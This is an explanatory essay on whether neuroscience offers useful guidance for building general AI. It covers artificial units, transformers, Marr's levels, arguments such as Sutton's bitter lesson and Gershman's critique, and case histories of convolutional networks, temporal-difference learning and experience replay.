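# Whether brain-inspired design still offers useful guidance for building general AI

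## What brain-inspired design means and what is in dispute

Brain-inspired design is the practice of choosing an AI system's task, architecture, learning rule or hardware because of something known about brains. It is as old as AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between its simulated cells. Today's large language models (LLMs) descend from this work. They are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. But most of their recent progress came from scaling, which means using more data, bigger networks and more computation.

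Researchers who want to bring neuroscience and AI closer together call their work NeuroAI. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* explains that the word covers two programmes, one that uses neural networks as models of the brain and one that uses findings about the brain to build better AI. Each programme helps the other, but success in one does not guarantee success in the other. For example, engineers could learn nothing new about building networks from an excellent network model of the visual cortex.

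### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It receives chemical messengers, called neurotransmitters, on branches called dendrites. Some neurotransmitters make the cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. When the cell fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, whose endings release neurotransmitters towards the next cells. The junction between two cells is called a synapse. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways between neurons grow stronger with use and weaker without it, so much of learning consists of changes at synapses.

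The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses vary more. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives 100 trillion connections, while Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives 600 trillion, based on about 7,000 synapses per neuron. Comparisons between the size of a brain and the size of a model can therefore differ sixfold depending on the estimate used. Size is also not all that matters, since a bee manages complex tasks with around 100,000 neurons.

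An artificial unit, the "neuron" of a neural network, keeps very little of this. It is a small calculation. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple rule such as "output the total if it is positive, otherwise output zero". In symbols:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.5. If the first and third inputs are 1 and the second is 0, the total and the output are both 0.25. If the second input is also 1, the total drops to −0.55 and the unit outputs zero. The weights act like synapses, and the negative weight acts like a synapse that holds a cell back. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, which are what people count when they say a model has so many billion parameters.

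Units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In an image network, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine those into ears or whole faces. The network develops these detectors through training, and nobody writes them by hand. During training, the network produces an answer, a formula measures how wrong it is, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out whether a small increase in each weight would reduce or increase the error. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples.

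Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and artificial units omit much of the detail of real neurons. Real neurons differ from one another in shape, chemistry and timing. Slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole brain regions behave over seconds to minutes. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern network needs between five and eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Nobody can tell from these differences alone which omissions matter. Some of the missing detail may be essential to intelligence, and some may only keep the cell alive.

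### How current models work

Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that includes information about its position in the text. Its central operation, attention, calculates how strongly each pair of tokens is related. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a well-trained model links "it" strongly to "ball" and adds information from the numbers for "ball" to the numbers for "it".

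Little of this looks like a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points to two differences. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by weights, but attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons. A transformer also lacks the kind of running internal state that a brain uses to remember what just happened, so it keeps track of its last word by adding that word to its input and processing the longer input.

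The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such a model in stages. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text or other data, and an LLM learns to predict the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Since about 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer than from size alone.

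The usual unit for this computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would need about three million years to do that many.

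### Marr's levels

"Copying the brain" can mean very different things, and researchers usually distinguish them using levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) proposed four nearly independent levels for describing the nervous system. His later book *Vision* used three, which became standard: the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what steps and representations it uses), and the implementation level (what physical parts carry out the steps).

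In face recognition, the problem at the computational level is to give the same name to very different images of one person, whether in sunlight, in profile or ten years older, and different names to two people who look much alike. One algorithm could measure the distances between eyes, nose and mouth and look for the nearest match in a list. Another could pass the image through layers of detectors, from edges up to whole faces, and compare the resulting pattern with stored patterns. Either could run on neurons in the visual cortex or on transistors in a chip. A border guard and an automatic passport gate solve the same problem at the computational level, though one uses neurons and the other transistors, and their algorithms may differ too.

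Marr also observed that the choice of mechanism depends on the available hardware. An algorithm may exist in brains because it suits cells that are slow and noisy but richly connected. A chip is fast and exact, and uses far more energy moving data than doing arithmetic, so a different algorithm may suit it better. Designers therefore can't be sure how many of Marr's levels to copy. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) expect detailed physical simulation of a brain to be many years off and very inefficient as computation. They also warn that copying only the upper levels may miss details that make brains robust.

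### What engineers can borrow

The loosest form of brain-inspired design borrows the tasks that brains learn. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, note that infants learn first by watching, then by predicting the results of their own movements, and later by experimenting. They suggest the same order as a curriculum for robots. A robot could follow that curriculum even if none of its wiring were modelled on an infant's brain.

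Engineers can borrow more specifically from the brain's architecture, the arrangement of its units. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small pattern at every position in an image, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's finding that the visual cortex of cats processes images in stages. Engineers can also redesign the individual unit. The Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks* describes a network that Dmitri Chklovskii's team built from "rectified spectral units", which pick out the features of the recent past that best predict what comes next. The team wanted to replace the standard unit, which is based on a decades-old understanding of the neuron.

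A learning rule determines how connections change with experience, and Hebb's principle is one candidate for a brain-inspired rule. Neuromodulators such as dopamine are another source of ideas. They signal whether and how much to learn, and these signals vary by brain region. Standard training doesn't control learning this finely.

Brain-inspired design also includes hardware such as Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which runs networks whose units communicate in spikes and computes only when a spike arrives. In contrast, the chips that run transformers multiply by billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input.

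Brain recordings can also serve as training data. A developer gives a trained network the pictures or sentences that a person or animal received during a recording session, then adjusts the weights to bring the network's internal activity closer to the recorded activity. This needs no theory of what the brain is doing. Mineault and colleagues list it among their proposals because it might help models learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

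Researchers disagree about which AI techniques were borrowed from neuroscience. Zador and colleagues include the transformer's attention mechanism, since the cortex also has to direct limited resources to the relevant input. According to The Transmitter's essay on transformers, the word sounds biological, but most cognitive neuroscientists would not call the operation attention. If "brain-inspired" means chosen because of something known about brains, the answer depends on the designers' reasons, not on resemblances noticed afterwards.

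### Two questions that are easy to run together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The leading models no longer fit this definition. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

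Such results leave open whether these systems have general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. They also make it less obvious what to compare the systems with. The benchmark question is whether human general intelligence is a sensible standard for measuring AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is not, because people are specialists in whatever mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defends the human standard. He argues that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that artificial general intelligence would be a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task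 people can.

The blueprint question is whether knowledge of how the brain works helps engineers build better AI. It is separate from the question of whether AI should aim to match human intelligence, and a person can say yes to either and no to the other. A company might try to match the versatility of a well-educated adult, which is one published definition of artificial general intelligence, using transformers, more data and more chips but no ideas from neuroscience. Conversely, a fly's visual system is tuned to the way the scene streams past during its own flight. An engineer who copied that tuning into a small drone would be using a brain as a blueprint, but would have no reason to measure the drone against human intelligence.

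Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, is a less clear-cut example. He rejects human generality as the goal of the field, yet he has proposed an architecture that learns by predicting future states of the world in abstract form. Zador and colleagues think this resembles the way infants learn, but the resemblance does not show that the idea came from studying infants.

How well a model performs compared with people is a separate question from whether ideas from the brain would help build it. When a model outperforms people, its performance doesn't show whether those ideas would have produced it sooner or with fewer resources. The solution may also come from outside neuroscience when a model lacks a skill that people have. Much of the case for NeuroAI depends on inferring from such a gap that the solution should come from biology.

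Zador and colleagues expect neuroscience to supply the next AI architectures when the present ones reach their limits. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, sees neuroscience as at most a check on direction. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that exploit the falling cost of computation win in the long run. Readers usually take this to mean that neuroscience is unnecessary, but the essay never mentions brains, and Sutton is criticizing researchers who build their own ideas about thinking into their systems.

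## Arguments from theory for and against copying the brain

### The existence proof

The simplest argument for brain-inspired design is that the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, assume that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a general AI would work. They conclude that engineers should study the brain closely, because it suggests where to search for a design that works.

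People have general intelligence and their brains are physical objects, so it follows almost directly that a physical system can have it. The claim that the brain is a good place to look for a design also needs the premise that working designs are rare, and we can't tell from one example how rare they are.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million candidate designs and ten of them work. An engineer who picks designs at random needs roughly 100,000 attempts. If studying the brain narrows the field to 1,000 designs, five of which work, the engineer needs only about 200. But if 10,000 of the million work, picking at random takes about 100 attempts, which is fewer than the 200 needed by the engineer who followed the brain, even before counting the work of studying it.

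A bolder version of the argument is that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should manage it fairly soon. But anyone who considers this question belongs to a species in which intelligence evolved, and that would be true even if it had evolved on only one planet in a trillion. The fact that it evolved here is therefore weak evidence about how hard it was for evolution to produce.

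Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years optimising the circuits with which animals perceive and move, and abstract thought is a recent addition that depends on them. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) infer from this that most of the work of building general AI is matching the abilities of animals, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as a real beaver does.

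Since 2022, AI has not acquired animal abilities before abstract reasoning. Models without bodies now do original mathematics, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture showed, but Zador and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. A defender of the animal-first approach can reply that LLMs benefited indirectly from human bodies, because they learned from text written by people who had them. That may be right, but engineers still reached abstract reasoning without first building a system with an animal's abilities.

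Hassabis now uses the existence proof for a different purpose, to set a benchmark for general AI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he again calls the brain the only existence proof of general intelligence. He argues that nobody will know for sure that an AI is fully general until it matches everything the brain can do. On design, he expects today's foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) to form the backbone of any general AI, but he regards it as an open question whether scaling them will be enough.

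Future observations could not overturn the claim that general intelligence is possible, but they could greatly weaken the claim that brain-like designs are a good place to search for it. This would happen if engineers reached general intelligence with a design that owed little to brains, or if, among many designs, the ones closer to the brain did no better than the rest.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton bases his argument on the history of AI. In 1997 a chess program that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer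 vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and other features that researchers had chosen. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a method that used far more computation did better.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a plain one that uses four times the computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the plain program catches up in four years at no extra cost. Built-in knowledge could in principle gain from cheaper computation too, but Sutton observes that in practice it complicates a method and makes it harder to scale. His conclusion therefore depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and on search and learning gaining more from this than methods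 full of human knowledge.

Sutton's argument leaves room for some brain-inspired design. He wants researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, such as simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only methods that can discover such things. This would rule out a hand-written theory of how people recognise a chair but allow the learning rule that lets a child come to recognise chairs, even if that rule comes from neuroscience. The exact line is hard to draw, though. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which itself assumes a kind of symmetry, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

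The brain may itself be an example of the bitter lesson. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, ask whether brains learn to perceive and act by brute-force fitting, as neural networks do when they adjust millions of weights over millions of examples. If so, copying the brain's way of learning would be close to what scaling already does.

Sutton's recent work goes further and takes animals as a model. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the useful human data in fields such as mathematics and coding is running out, and that further progress needs data that an AI agent generates by acting and observing the results. An animal keeps what it learns from a single stream of actions and observations that lasts for years, whereas a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents to have similarly long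 streams, with rewards that come from real consequences. A health assistant, for example, would learn from changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice.

However, they don't want agents to copy human thought. They think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and they warn that an AI trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit its errors. For example, an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits.

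In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast episode, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs fit the bitter lesson only in part. They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He argued that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, without being given examples of the correct action: "Squirrels don't go to school." He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutton therefore relies on biology himself, even though people quote his essay against copying it, but he draws on the study of behaviour rather than recordings of neurons.

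Patel objected that people do imitate. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. Patel also asked why engineers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said nothing rules this out in principle, but researchers who start from human knowledge have always got locked into it. He admitted that his explanation for this was speculation.

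On this last point, the evidence so far favours Patel, at least in mathematics. Leading developers already use reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the results include new mathematics. Even AlphaProof, the Olympiad-medal-winning system that Silver and Sutton cite as an example, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people before it generated 100 million of its own. Sutton replied to Patel that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

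Silver is now running a more direct test at his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a system meant to discover everything from its own experience, with no pre-training. If the system stalled while models that start from human text kept improving, Sutton's case against LLMs would look weak.

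NeuroAI researchers also appeal to history. Zador and colleagues point out that perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers each brought abilities that earlier designs lacked, and that none of them came from scaling the design before it. Some people who helped bring about the scaling era also think new ideas are due. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow. All of this is consistent with the bitter lesson, which is about the kind of idea that lasts. Transformers were a new idea, and they succeeded because they made good use of more computation. Even if new ideas are needed, they may not come from neuroscience.

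A design with a lot of built-in knowledge would count against the bitter lesson if it kept its lead while everyone's computation grew a hundredfold. The lesson would no longer apply if computation stopped getting cheaper. Sutton told Patel that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### The innocent eye

Borrowing a learning rule from the brain assumes that researchers can find the rule by examining a brain. The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman doubts this. In *Just looking* (2021), he criticised the long-standing advice to neuroscience students to "just look" at their data without preconceptions, whether by eye or, more recently, with algorithms, because it hides how much theory the looking requires. He applied the point to AI in his 2024 essay on what AI has learned from the brain.

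The argument is that researchers have to decide what kind of structure to look for in recordings of neurons, and that this decision depends on the theories they already have. Many of the most influential theories in neuroscience came from other fields. Claude Shannon's information theory, which engineers use to measure how much information a signal can carry, led to models of how the senses encode the world efficiently. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, led to models of memory, and statistical decision theory led to models of how animals weigh evidence before choosing. So when AI researchers say they are taking computational principles from the brain, they are often reusing ideas that neuroscience got from mathematics, physics and engineering.

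Suppose a laboratory records from a thousand neurons while a monkey watches drifting dots and decides which way they are moving. A researcher who knows information theory might calculate how many bits the neurons carry about the dots. One who knows decision theory might notice that some cells behave like a running total of the evidence for "left". A researcher who knew neither theory would have the same recordings but little idea how to interpret them.

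If the borrowing is very loose, almost any neural network counts as brain-inspired, and the claim that inspiration helps means almost nothing. Closer borrowing requires engineers to choose which details to copy, and Gershman argues that they can't do so without already having a computational framework. Zador and colleagues partly agree in their 2022 paper, where they call identifying which details matter and which engineers can ignore part of the field's greatest challenge. They propose training researchers in both neuroscience and AI, which makes sense if Gershman is right that people have to supply the theory themselves.

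In 2026 Zador and colleagues placed more emphasis on better data. Researchers have now mapped the complete wiring of the fruit fly's brain, can record from tens of thousands of neurons at once and can switch chosen types of cell on and off with light. Zador and colleagues argue that these advances make it possible to extract engineering principles from brains, where earlier work offered only loose analogies. Gershman's objection applies to most of this, since he thinks researchers lack ideas about what to look for, and bigger recordings don't provide them. Switching cells on and off is more promising because it can show that a theory is wrong, but researchers still have to come up with the theory.

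The argument proves less than it might appear to, because all science needs prior theory. Johannes Kepler learned something new about the planets by describing their orbits with ellipses, which Greek mathematicians had studied many centuries earlier. Likewise, a neuroscientist with a borrowed theory can find out which of several known algorithms the brain uses. But the argument does undermine the hope that brain data will give engineers an algorithm nobody had thought of. A clear counterexample would be a principle with no precedent in mathematics or engineering that researchers found in brain recordings and then used to improve an AI system.

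### Convergence

Gershman offers convergence as a weaker substitute for inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the match is a fairly good sign that the algorithm is on the right track, at least if the goal is human-like intelligence. He describes convergence as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. It is most useful when ordinary tests can't show which candidate algorithm is better.

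Hassabis and colleagues had proposed a stronger form of this idea in 2017, which they called validation. They thought that if an algorithm works poorly in machines but proves central to how the brain functions, engineers should redouble their efforts to make it work.

How much a match with the brain is worth depends on how the match came about. Suppose an engineer thinks a new algorithm has a 30% chance of being important for general intelligence. Suppose also that neuroscientists would find signs of it in the brain 60% of the time if it is important, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Once they find such signs, the chance that it is important becomes

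(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

That useful gain could nearly disappear if the neuroscientists got the idea from the engineers and went looking for it. With so much data and so many ways to analyse it, they might find something that fits half the time even when the algorithm is unimportant. Raising the 20% to 50% lowers the probability to about 0.34.

Gershman notes that computational neuroscientists have long taken their ideas from AI, so discoveries made independently in the two fields are the most valuable kind. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from changes in one's own predictions, may be one. Zador and colleagues write that Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised it independently of Wolfram Schultz's discovery of a matching signal in dopamine neurons.

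Neurons would struggle to carry out the transformer's attention operation, so an engineer who relied on convergence in 2017 might have underrated the most successful architecture of the following decade. But Zador and colleagues suggest that "fast weights", brief changes in synapses that store recent context, could do a similar job to the transformer's context window. Whether attention has converged with the brain depends on how closely the two have to match, and the recordings can't be used to determine that.

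The heuristic is at least easy to test. Someone could list the algorithms that engineers proposed in a given decade, note which ones neuroscientists later found evidence for in the brain, and check whether those eventually did better than the rest. If they didn't, convergence would be of little use as a guide.

### Different constraints

Sceptics of brain-inspired design often remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They argue that the brain's features evolved under different limits from those of a data centre, so the best design for a data centre is probably different, and those features may not be useful there.

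Zador and colleagues replied in a 2022 paper that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Their more basic objection to the comparison is that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. Designers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch how birds do it. On this argument, whether the brain is a useful model for AI design depends on whether human intelligence is the standard AI should be measured against. The argument carries less weight with anyone who rejects that standard, as Yann LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, now does.

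The reply also needs to be tested for each limit separately, beginning with energy. A neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy to spike than to stay silent, and a typical cell in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Digital chips have no such difference in energy use between ones and zeros, so they gain less from silence. Zador and colleagues point out that energy already limits who can build and run AI, and that sparse activity, in which only a few cells fire at a time, is also more robust to noise and conveys more for each unit of activity. The point about energy is stronger, since noise resistance matters less on hardware that makes very few errors. Gershman accepts a version of the energy point. He thinks that AI can progress without biology but that biology is a useful guide for engineers who want to save energy.

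Brains and chips face similar limits on wiring. A brain has to fit inside a head and run on slow cells, and it sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones at least as heavily as it sends them forward. Current models mostly pass signals forward and add more layers, partly because, according to Zador and colleagues, engineers lack an efficient way to train networks with loops. But moving data around a chip takes a lot of energy, which brains avoid by storing and processing information in the same place. Engineers might well copy the brain here, since the problem is the same.

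The genome can pass on only a compact set of rules, so every child has to learn about the world again. Sutton told Patel that a digital mind could learn once and then serve as the starting point for copies, which would avoid a huge amount of repeated learning. A company that can copy billions of trained weights has little need for a compact set of starting rules. Zador and colleagues still want to replace random starting weights with structured ones that a short set of developmental rules would generate. They expect this to reduce the data a model needs and to make later learning easier. To show these benefits, their structured weights would have to outperform copied weights as well as random ones. For now, the approach is a goal on their research roadmap.

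The best reply in defence of NeuroAI concerns systems with bodies. An owl's hearing is calibrated to the shape of its head, which is no use to a model that only processes text. That kind of calibration is useful to a robot, which, like an animal, has to act on noisy and partial information, deal with objects it has never met, and avoid mistakes it can't undo. Zador and colleagues complain that most robots are rigid because rigid bodies are easier to describe mathematically, and that separate teams usually design the body and the controller. Animals' bodies and brains evolved together, so tendons can store and release energy, which leaves the nervous system with less to do.

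If sparse activity or feedback loops made a model more capable even when it had all the energy and chips it could use, that would count against the argument from different constraints. If they helped only under limits like the brain's, such as those of a battery-powered drone, that would support the argument.

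## What AI has taken from neuroscience: case histories and citation counts

Sutton describes the history of AI as a series of successes for methods that exploit computation, while supporters of NeuroAI credit the study of brains and animals with many of the field's best ideas. They usually cite convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning, experience replay and attention. But engineers kept only some of the biology in these cases, and sometimes they had the idea before neuroscientists did.

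### Convolutional networks

In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They shone spots and bars of light onto a screen and noted which positions made a cell fire. Each cell responded only to light in one region of the cat's view, called its receptive field. Light excited the cell in some parts of that region and inhibited it in others, often in parallel strips, so the most effective stimulus was a bar or edge at a particular angle. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel called these simple cells and contrasted them with complex cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle anywhere within a larger area. They proposed that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

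Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this scheme into a network in 1980 and called it the neocognitron. Its layers came in pairs. The first layer of each pair detected features, and the second responded if a feature appeared anywhere near a given spot. With several such pairs, the network could recognise a digit that had shifted or changed shape a little. It learned without labels or backpropagation, by strengthening the connections of the unit that responded most strongly to a pattern. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar design with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes from the US mail. After training on 7,291 images of digits, the network misread 5% of 2,007 others.

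Both networks assume that the same detectors are useful everywhere in the image, so copies of a detector at different positions share one set of weights. The first layer of LeCun's network had 12 kinds of detector, each looking at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and repeated at 64 positions, which makes 768 units with 19,968 connections. Sharing cut the number of values that training had to set from 19,968 to 1,068, made up of 25 weights for each kind of detector and one bias for each unit. It also means that a detector that learns to find a curve in one part of the image can find it in any other. Sharing helped a great deal because the network had only 7,291 examples to learn from.

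The cats' cells did not follow this rule. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that some receptive fields had a long narrow centre with broad flanks, others had a large centre with slit-like flanks, and some were lopsided. They ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. In 1974 the pair showed that receptive fields grow with distance from the centre of gaze. Brains also have no obvious way to share weights, since thousands of separate synapses in different places would have to change in step.

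Gershman concludes from this comparison that the visual system did inspire convolutional networks, but that the assumption that made them practical contradicted the data. The 1974 paper partly supports that assumption, because its main point was that the cortex is surprisingly uniform. Receptive fields are larger away from the centre of gaze, but less cortex serves each degree of the view there, so each patch of cortex does much the same job on a coarser image. Repeating one detector across the image is therefore a fair simplification of the biology at the scale of these patches, though a poor description of individual cells.

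Neuroscience came first in this case, by about 20 years. Engineers borrowed the arrangement of local detectors followed by units that tolerate small shifts, but ignored the cells' sensitivity to movement and the differences between them. They also did not need an accurate theory of the visual cortex. Models that follow Hubel and Wiesel's description account for a surprisingly small share of the activity recorded there.

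### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning drew on psychology before it drew on neuroscience. In one standard experiment, an animal learns that a light predicts a shock. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light, and the animal learns almost nothing about the tone, because the light already predicts the shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner captured this in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn in proportion to how wrong their predictions were. But the rule treats each trial as a single event, so it doesn't explain how a cue gains value when it comes well before the reward.

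Temporal-difference learning extends the rule across time by comparing each prediction with the next one. Its error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation and s′ the next, V is the total reward the learner predicts from a situation onwards, r is the reward it receives in moving from s to s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the learner predicted, so it raises V(s).

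In a simple example, each trial consists of a tone, then a light, then a sip of juice worth 1. With γ at 0.9, all predictions start at zero, and each update adds half of δ to the prediction. On the first trial, no juice arrives between the tone and the light and both predictions are zero, so δ is 0. When the juice arrives after the light, δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction for the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to light gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the prediction for the tone rises to 0.225, even though juice never follows the tone directly. After many trials, the predictions settle at 1 for the light and 0.9 for the tone, and the errors on both steps disappear.

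Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981 that came close to this. In it, a unit learned from any change in its own output, and food was just another input that raised the output. The output therefore dropped when the food ended, which could weaken the connections that the food's arrival had strengthened. In the following years they worked out more exactly the problem a learner faces when reward comes late, and Sutton published the general theory in 1988. In 1990 they applied the new algorithm to conditioning in a book chapter.

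Gershman points out that the 1981 paper and the 1990 chapter relied on largely the same animal data. If the data had been a strong source of inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto would have had the algorithm in 1981. In between, they gained a clearer idea of the engineering problem. This is a good argument against the claim that engineers get their algorithms directly from data, but it shows less about influence in general. Sutton and Barto got the problem of predicting events over time from the animal experiments, and their interest in conditioning may have helped them solve it. But engineers had been near the idea for decades. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 already adjusted its evaluation of a position to match its evaluation of later ones.

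The best-known biological evidence came afterwards. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the cells' activity matches δ. An unexpected drop of juice makes them fire in a burst. Once the monkey knows that a cue predicts juice, the burst comes at the cue, and the juice has little effect. If the juice fails to arrive, firing dips when it was due. The worked example gives the same pattern after training, when an unexpected tone produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, juice that arrives on time produces 0, and missing juice produces −1.

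Schultz did not make the recordings to test the algorithm, which makes this a fairly strong case of convergence, though it took theorists who already knew temporal-difference learning to recognise it. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind found that a program learns better if it predicts the full range of possible rewards, not only the average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine cells in mice seem to do something similar, with some cells tuned to more optimistic predictions than others. Engineers had both temporal-difference learning and this later method working before anyone found them in the brain, so the neuroscience increased confidence in the algorithms but did not produce them.

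### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published an agent that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It used a convolutional network trained with a form of temporal-difference learning, a combination that tends to be unstable. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to the current scene and overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. DeepMind's agent kept a store of its last million frames and trained on random samples from it. Removing only this store cut the agent's score on Breakout from about 317 to about 10.

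The developers described experience replay as biologically inspired and linked it to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings showed that the cells often repeat their original order many times faster.

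However, Long-Ji Lin, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had used experience replay in reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's report. When DeepMind first described its Atari agent, in 2013, the team credited the method to Lin and cited no neuroscience for it. The team added the link to the hippocampus in the 2015 paper, which used essentially the same method. It is hard to say which field had the idea first, because Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores experiences temporarily so that the cortex can reorganise them later.

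The theory behind DeepMind's comparison also drew partly on research into artificial networks. In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain needs both a fast store and a slow learner. Replay mixes old memories with new ones, so the slow learner can take in the new without losing the old. Part of their evidence that it would otherwise lose the old ones was a 1989 finding by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that a neural network that had learned one set of sums forgot them when it learned another.

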